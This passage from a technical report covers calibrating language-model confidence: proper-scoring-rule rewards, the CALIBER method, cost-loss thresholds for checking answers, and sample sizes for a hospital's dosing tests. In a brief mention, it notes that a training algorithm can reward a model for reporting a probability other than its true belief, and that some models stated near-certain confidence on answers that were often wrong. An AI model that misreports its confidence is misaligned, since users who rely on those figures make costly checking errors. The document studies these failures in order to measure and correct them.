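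The comparisons in the table concern verifiable rewards, not preference tuning. Two further runs on HotpotQA come closer to testing a repair because they started from released models that had already been post-trained. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.79 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.34 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58 for OLMo 2 and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3. It improved more on the other sets, from 0.56 to 0.65 for OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.71 for Qwen3. The Brier term can therefore help after post-training, but neither model matched the resolution that Qwen2.5-7B reached on HotpotQA when trained from its base version.

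### Choosing a scoring rule

The flaw in the logarithmic reward disappears when the model cannot choose what it assigns a probability to. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events such as elections and inflation figures. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date and gave the probability of a fixed event, so it could not raise its score by picking an event that was sure not to happen.

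One trial compared five proper scores as rewards, training on 7,076 questions and testing on 965. Three were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from the beta family, which lets the designer choose the probabilities at which errors count most. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. AUROC here is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not.

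| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, and the differences between the best ones were small. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the logarithmic and Brier rewards, the average Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166, and the average AUROCs were equal. The logarithmic reward had the lower average ECE (0.043 compared with 0.066), but its worst run had a higher ECE than the best run with the Brier reward. The Beta(8,8) reward did worst in the main comparison, perhaps because it barely distinguishes between forecasts far from 50%.

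In a statistical breakdown of the gains from the logarithmic and Brier rewards, about three fifths came from reducing systematic bias. The starting model had often set probabilities too high, and the trained models gave lower ones. Recalibration could probably have made a similar correction without retraining.

Even with a proper score, the training algorithm can also reward a model for reporting something other than the true probability. GRPO usually divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question, and many developers add a KL penalty. Turtel and colleagues left out both because either could have this effect.

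### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a reasoning model to state its confidence both before it starts reasoning and after it has an answer. The reward uses squared error to compare the first estimate with the model's success rate across attempts at that problem, and the second with whether this particular answer is right. The model also earns a reward for correctness.

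Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, were trained on mathematics problems with numeric answers. The results below are for 1,000 other problems and use the later figure wherever a model states two.

| Reward | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
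| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

CALIBER clearly improved on the reward of Damani and colleagues for the smaller model but not for the larger one. The 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had nearly the lowest ECE in the table, but its confidence was almost useless for finding errors. Finlay and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each model to report using these same 1,000 problems, so all the figures probably make the models look somewhat better than they are.

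The 30B model made 183 errors per 1,000 answers when trained with CALIBER, compared with 167 when trained with the right-or-wrong reward. CALIBER's better resolution could more than make up for this, but only if someone checks the doubtful answers. Assuming that the confidence values roughly follow bell curves, rechecking the 200 least certain answers would leave about 90 errors with CALIBER and about 130 with the right-or-wrong reward.

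On other subjects, CALIBER's calibration ranged from very good to poor. The 30B model had an ECE of 0.025 on difficult science questions and 0.111 on trivia. On SimpleQA, it was right only 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.40. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the early and later figures, ECE on these subjects got worse for both models. This supports their view that each figure's target should match the information available to the model at that point.

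### What each repair requires

The numbers of known answers below are those used in the trials, not minimum requirements.

| Repair | Known answers | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating stated percentages | Yes | Replies only |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | Token probabilities |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | Yes, usually more | Token probabilities and usually activations |
| BaseCal | None | The tuned model's replies and the base model's weights |
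| DiCal | None | Both models' weights to find the temperature, then token probabilities |
| Retraining on exam questions | 3,000 | The tuned model's weights |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 15,000 to 20,000 | Weights and a reinforcement-learning system |
| CALIBER | 30,000 | Weights and a reinforcement-learning system |

A hospital that runs an open model could use any of these methods if it had enough checked doses. With a commercial model, it usually can't use the methods that require access to the weights, and only the developer can correct the reward model or limit the DPO margin during tuning. If the hospital sees only the model's replies, it can still compare the stated percentages with its own checked answers, much as conformal adjustment does for ranges. It might find that when the model states 99% confidence in a dose, the dose is correct 93% of the time.

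## Testing a tuned model for a costly use

A hospital may find that its model's doses are right only 93% of the time when the model gives 99% confidence. It still has to decide whether to check those doses, which depends on how much a check costs and how much harm an error does. A simple rule that weather forecasters use for such decisions also works for a model's answers.

### The cost-loss model

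Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. In the model, someone at risk from bad weather, such as a council responsible for icy roads, can pay *C* for protection or risk losing *L*. Gritting the roads costs *C* whether or not ice forms. If the chance of ice is *q*, leaving them ungritted costs *qL* on average, so the council should grit whenever *q* is greater than *C*/*L*.

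For a model's answer, the protection is a check and the bad weather is an error. The user should check an answer when

chance of error > cost of a check / loss from an error.

If a pharmacist's check costs 20 and a wrong dose costs 1,000, the cost ratio is 2%, so the pharmacist should skip the check only if the dose is at least 98% likely to be right. Another user of the same model with a different cost ratio needs a different threshold.

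Instead of estimating costs in money, a pharmacist could name the error rate at which checking and not checking seem equally good. Richardson points out that risk-averse people will name a lower rate than the cost ratio implies, because they will accept extra checking to avoid the worst outcome.

The rule needs reliable probabilities. Murphy showed in 1977 that reliable probability forecasts are worth more than fixed policies at every cost ratio, but unreliable ones can be worth less than fixed policies at some ratios. In Murphy's examples, moderately unreliable forecasts still did better at most ratios. High-precision work is probably an exception because its cost ratios are low, so a few points of overconfidence can change the decision.

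### What the 1,000 answers cost

In the earlier example, a model gave 900 answers at 99% confidence, and 72 of them were wrong. It gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence, and 50 of those were wrong. Suppose an error costs 1,000 and a check catches every error. The table shows the total cost of each policy.

| Policy | Checks cost 20 | Checks cost 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 122,000 | 122,000 |
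| Use the stated confidence | 74,000 | 82,000 |
| Use the recalibrated confidence | 20,000 | 82,000 |
| Check everything | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Check only the wrong answers | 2,440 | 12,200 |

If a check costs 20 and an error costs 1,000, the cost ratio is 2%, so an answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 2%. A user who trusts the model's stated 99% confidence expects only 1% of those answers to be wrong and doesn't check them. Checking the other 100 answers costs 2,000, and the 72 errors among the 900 confident answers cost 72,000, for a total of 74,000. Recalibration shows that 8% of the confident answers are wrong, so the user should check every answer, which reduces the total to 20,000.

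If a check costs 100, the cost ratio is 10%, and both versions of the confidence lead to the same decision. The 8% error rate is now low enough to accept. Checking only the doubtful answers costs 82,000, which is 18,000 less than checking everything. That is about a fifth of what the user could save by knowing exactly which answers were wrong.

Overconfidence therefore costs money only when the cost ratio lies between the model's stated error rate and its true error rate, which for the confident answers here means between 1% and 8%. Even after recalibration, this model's confidence helps the user decide which answers to check only when the ratio is between 8% and 50%. The user should check every answer if the ratio is below 8% and none if it is above 50%.

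Suppose tuning also raises the model's confidence in the 100 doubtful answers to 99%. Recalibration can then only give every answer the same 12.2% chance of being wrong. If each check costs 100, the user now has to check everything and loses the saving of 18,000. If each check costs 20, the user loses nothing, because they were already checking everything.

To save money at a ratio of 2%, the user needs a signal that shows which of the confident answers are more likely to be wrong. If a second signal, such as a probe, split the 900 confident answers into 700 with 7 errors and 200 with 65, the user could accept the 700 and check the other 300. This would cost 13,000 instead of 20,000.

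A good Brier score doesn't guarantee such a saving. Richardson explains that the Brier score, expressed as an improvement over a constant forecast, equals the overall value to users whose cost ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Users in high-precision work mostly have ratios near 0. For heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, European forecasts achieved only 6% of the possible improvement over the constant forecast. Yet users with the most favourable cost ratio could get about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. A hospital should therefore calculate both the Brier score and the costs at its own ratio.

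The estimates of cost and loss need as much care as the probabilities. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found that changing assumptions about losses and prevention costs often substantially altered conclusions based on forecasting skill alone. In the 1,000-answer example, a rough estimate of the cost of a check would be enough, because the recalibrated policy is the same for any cost below 80.

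### Checkers who miss errors

Real checkers miss some errors. If the pharmacist catches 90% of them, a check costing 20 prevents an average loss of only 900 when the answer is wrong, and the threshold rises from 2% to 2.2%. Checking all 1,000 answers then costs 32,200, including the losses from about 12 missed errors.

Checkers can also change right answers to wrong ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, accounts for this with *r*, the chance that an answer is wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile only if the chance of error beforehand exceeds *r* plus the cost ratio. With an *r* of 1% and a cost ratio of 2%, the threshold is 3%. If a group of answers is already 99.5% right, this reviewer would raise the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, so review wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free.

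A hospital can measure *r* by mixing known errors and known correct answers into the cases it sends for review. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when to deploy software agents, likewise evaluates human review as part of the system instead of assuming it works.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means accepting some of a model's answers and rejecting the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for weighing errors against rejected cases. Researchers usually plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted.

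*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives figures for such a curve. The model answered 7.3% of 1,218 test questions incorrectly. It made 25 errors (2.6%) in its 975 most confident answers and none in its 427 most confident.

If a check costs 20 and an error costs 1,000, a cost ratio of 2%, accepting 80% of the answers would be a mistake. Accepting these top 975 answers costs 29,860, more than the 24,360 it costs to check everything, while accepting only the top 427 costs 15,820. The 548 answers between the two cut-offs contain all 25 errors in the top 975, an error rate of 4.6%, so they are worth checking. The user has to compare the cost ratio with the error rate near the cut-off, because the average for all accepted answers understates the error rate among the weaker ones.

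Low confidence can trigger a document lookup instead of a human check. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents only for trivia questions on which it was unsure. This achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the lookups.

Sometimes the best policy is to accept none of a model's answers. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested four language models, each with two prompts, on sorting IT support requests into eight categories. The penalty was 1 for sending a request to a person and 5 for a wrong category, so accepting an answer made sense only if it had at least an 80% chance of being right. After recalibration on 500 requests, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt had no answers with confidence above 80% among 1,000 new requests. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples in the prompt, had 19, all correct.

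One of the seven, GPT-4o-mini with examples, stated 100% confidence on every request and was right on 46%. Recalibration changed every 100% to 48%, which cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.541 to 0.021. A hospital that looked only at the recalibrated ECE would think the model was ready to use, even though the model was not accurate enough to sort any requests by itself. These were small models, and they received the category names without definitions, so larger models with better instructions might do well.

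By contrast, a simple statistical classifier trained on about 33,000 labelled requests was underconfident. Gupta's figures imply that its answers at 60–70% confidence were right about 85% of the time. Of the thresholds Gupta tested, 60% therefore had the lowest average cost, at 0.47 per request, compared with 0.76 for accepting every answer. Applying the 80% rule to the uncorrected confidence would have given an average cost of 0.56.

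### When errors differ in cost

A single threshold assumes that every error does the same harm, but a tenfold overdose of a strong opioid is much worse than a slightly low dose of paracetamol. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each of 15,000 questions its own error cost. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses *R* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the model should answer when

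*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ −*R*, or *p* ≥ (*L* − *R*)/(1 + *L*).

When *R* is 2, an error cost of 5 requires a 50% chance of being right, and an error cost of 99 requires 97%.

A more accurate model sometimes scored lower under these penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, Sol scored 0.73 and Gemini 0.82. Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, and Sol only 62%.

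Half the questions in *UtilityBench* call for a refusal, probably a much larger share than a pharmacy would see, so this ranking might not hold there. The benchmark also relies on language models to estimate how serious each error is by comparing the questions. Their ranking of 1,500 questions had a 0.71 correlation with people's ranking, which is good enough for comparing models but not for setting a hospital's thresholds. Pharmacists would have to decide how serious each error is for their own drugs.

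### The test procedure

The hospital should first draw a random sample of tasks from its own recent work. Two pharmacists should work out each answer independently, without seeing the model's, and label a case ambiguous if the record doesn't settle it. Lonkar counts an extracted financial fact as right only if every necessary part is right, including the unit and the period. For a dose, the parts would be the drug, the amount, the unit and the interval between doses.

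Before running the test, the hospital should fix the model version, the prompt, the tools and the settings. In a trial on 200 of Gupta's requests, a stricter prompt with a higher output limit raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 24.5% to 32.0% when the prompt included examples. Without examples, the same change lowered it from 34.5% to 25.0%. Accuracy can also depend on which company hosts the model. With examples, the Llama model's accuracy was 25.5% through one provider and 40.9% through another that listed a higher numerical precision.

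For each task, the hospital should record the model's answer and its confidence in the part of the answer the hospital will act on. Lonkar warns that high confidence in the characters of a number is little evidence of whether the number is a debit or a credit. A model could assign high confidence to the digits in a dose but have used the wrong patient's weight. The hospital should store token probabilities without rounding them. If a confidence is missing, it should send the answer to a pharmacist.

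The hospital should then score the results using AUROC, the Brier score and its parts, and a count of errors made at high confidence. It should score each important type of case separately as well as the whole sample.

The hospital should then recalibrate the model's confidence on one part of the sample and set the threshold from the cost ratio before looking at the other part. All the cases from one patient belong in the same part, or the results will look too good. If the hospital also has a maximum acceptable error rate, it can use the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). For each threshold, this method calculates an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that limit below the maximum.

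The second part of the sample is for a single test of the finished policy. Lonkar says that users must not relax the threshold after seeing the errors, and that the system doesn't qualify for unchecked use if no threshold meets the requirements. A hospital that kept adjusting the threshold until the test came out well would be fitting it to those particular cases.

Finally, the hospital should repeat the test after every model update. An update may include new preference tuning, which can change a model's confidence even if its accuracy stays about the same. Updates are easy to miss. Gupta notes that the name "gpt-4o-mini" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently serves, while the dated name of the Claude Haiku model in the same study refers to one version. Between updates, pharmacists should check a random sample of accepted doses, because otherwise nobody would see the confident errors.

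### How many answers to test

Showing that confident errors are rare takes many answers. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 answers. So if the hospital finds no errors in 2,995 confident answers, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. Lonkar gives the general formula for an error-free test at this level,

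*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − target error rate).

A target of 1% requires 299 answers without an error, and a target of 0.01% requires 29,956. If the only requirement is a cost ratio of 2%, 149 are enough.

The rule of three, a shortcut known to doctors, says that zero events in *n* cases imply a rate of at most 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported operations without complications. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the 427 error-free answers in the evidence-inference test, the limit is 0.7%. This is optimistic if someone chose the cut-off because no errors lay above it.

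Only accepted answers count toward the 2,995. If the model is confident enough on 35% of tasks, the hospital needs about 8,600 tasks with known answers, besides those it uses for recalibration. Separate claims about adults and children need separate samples. To have 95% confidence that both claims hold, the hospital could test each at 97.5%, which takes about 3,700 error-free accepted answers per group.

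A good model can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 answers without an error. A larger test that allows some errors is less likely to fail such a model. If the test allows one error, the hospital needs about 4,740 answers to reach the same conclusion. The hospital must choose the size of the test in advance, because the 95% figure would no longer hold if it added cases after each failure until the model passed.

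### Why the cases must be independent

The formula counts each answer as new evidence. If the hospital asks 300 questions ten times each, it gets 3,000 answers, but if the model repeats its mistakes, the answers provide little more evidence than 300 would. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 1%, ten times what the formula gives for 3,000 answers. Lonkar gives the same warning about pages from one bank statement and invoices that share a supplier's template.

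Language models repeat their mistakes. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took grade-school math problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They sampled several answers to each version and took a majority vote. On one problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions with the fraction 2/7. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly failed to multiply 35 by 43. Adding votes removed random errors, and the remaining errors were even more concentrated on a few inputs.

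A random sample of real tasks still gives a valid limit on the error rate when errors cluster on certain inputs, because it includes those inputs as often as they occur in practice. A hand-picked set may leave them out. If the model fails whenever a bottle contains a certain concentration, the hospital could see no errors in thousands of doses and then many after it changes to a supplier whose bottles have that concentration.

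Kim and colleagues used this concentration of errors to test models with fewer runs. Their method learns which inputs tend to cause errors, tests those more often, and gives each error less weight to correct for the extra testing. For example, if a drug concentration that often causes errors appears in 1% of real doses and 50% of test doses, each error on it counts for one fiftieth as much. In the best case, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many model runs to reach the same precision. Using the method, they also found that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

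The method needs many questions with known answers. A program can generate these for dose calculations by varying the weight, the dose per kilogram and the concentration, but not for diagnoses or ambiguous prescriptions. The mix of generated questions must also match the mix of doses used at the hospital, or the result may not apply there.

### Calibration when the work changes

A threshold can also fail when the mix of tasks changes. The dosing model described earlier was wrong on 4% of adult doses and 40% of children's. With five adults for every child, it was wrong on 10% overall. If a new children's clinic means that half the doses are for children, the model will be wrong on 22%, although neither the model nor its confidence has changed. At a cost ratio of 15%, the overall error rate would support accepting every answer before the clinic opens and checking every answer afterwards.

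Separate thresholds for adults and children would have avoided this problem, and would also have worked better before the change. But the hospital can set separate thresholds only for differences it knows about. Training a model to state its confidence accurately doesn't remove the risk either. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and its calibration was much worse on subjects outside its training.

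The hospital can watch for changes in the share of children, the drugs prescribed and the length of the records. A shift in the model's average confidence may also be a warning, but an overconfident model may report the same confidence on unfamiliar work. Random checks on accepted doses are therefore more dependable, although they are slow to detect rare errors. If 0.5% of accepted doses are wrong, a pharmacist who checks 20 a day will take ten days on average to find the first error.

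### When the answer can be checked directly

For some tasks, a program can check every answer at almost no cost. A spreadsheet, for example, can repeat the nurse's dose calculation for every prescription. The cost ratio is then close to zero, so the hospital should check every dose, however confident the model is.

Recomputing the dose doesn't check the numbers that go into it. If the model reads the weight as 81 kilograms instead of 18, the spreadsheet will produce the same wrong dose. It is better to leave the arithmetic to the spreadsheet, use the model only to find the inputs, and test the model's confidence in them. The spreadsheet can also compare each dose with the limit for the patient's age and weight.

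Lonkar lists several similar checks for accounts, such as whether an invoice's subtotal, tax and fees, less any discount, add up to its total, and whether each balance on a bank statement follows from the one before. A check may fail because of a mistake in the original document, not in the model's reading of it. The checks can also miss errors, since the figures may add up but belong to the wrong invoice.

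Software tests and computer-checked proofs work in the same way. A proof checker accepts or rejects every step of a proof, so the confidence of the model that wrote it is irrelevant. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the user meant, and software tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Asking a model to review its own answer is a much weaker check, because it may repeat the mistake, as the models did in the majority votes that Kim and colleagues studied.
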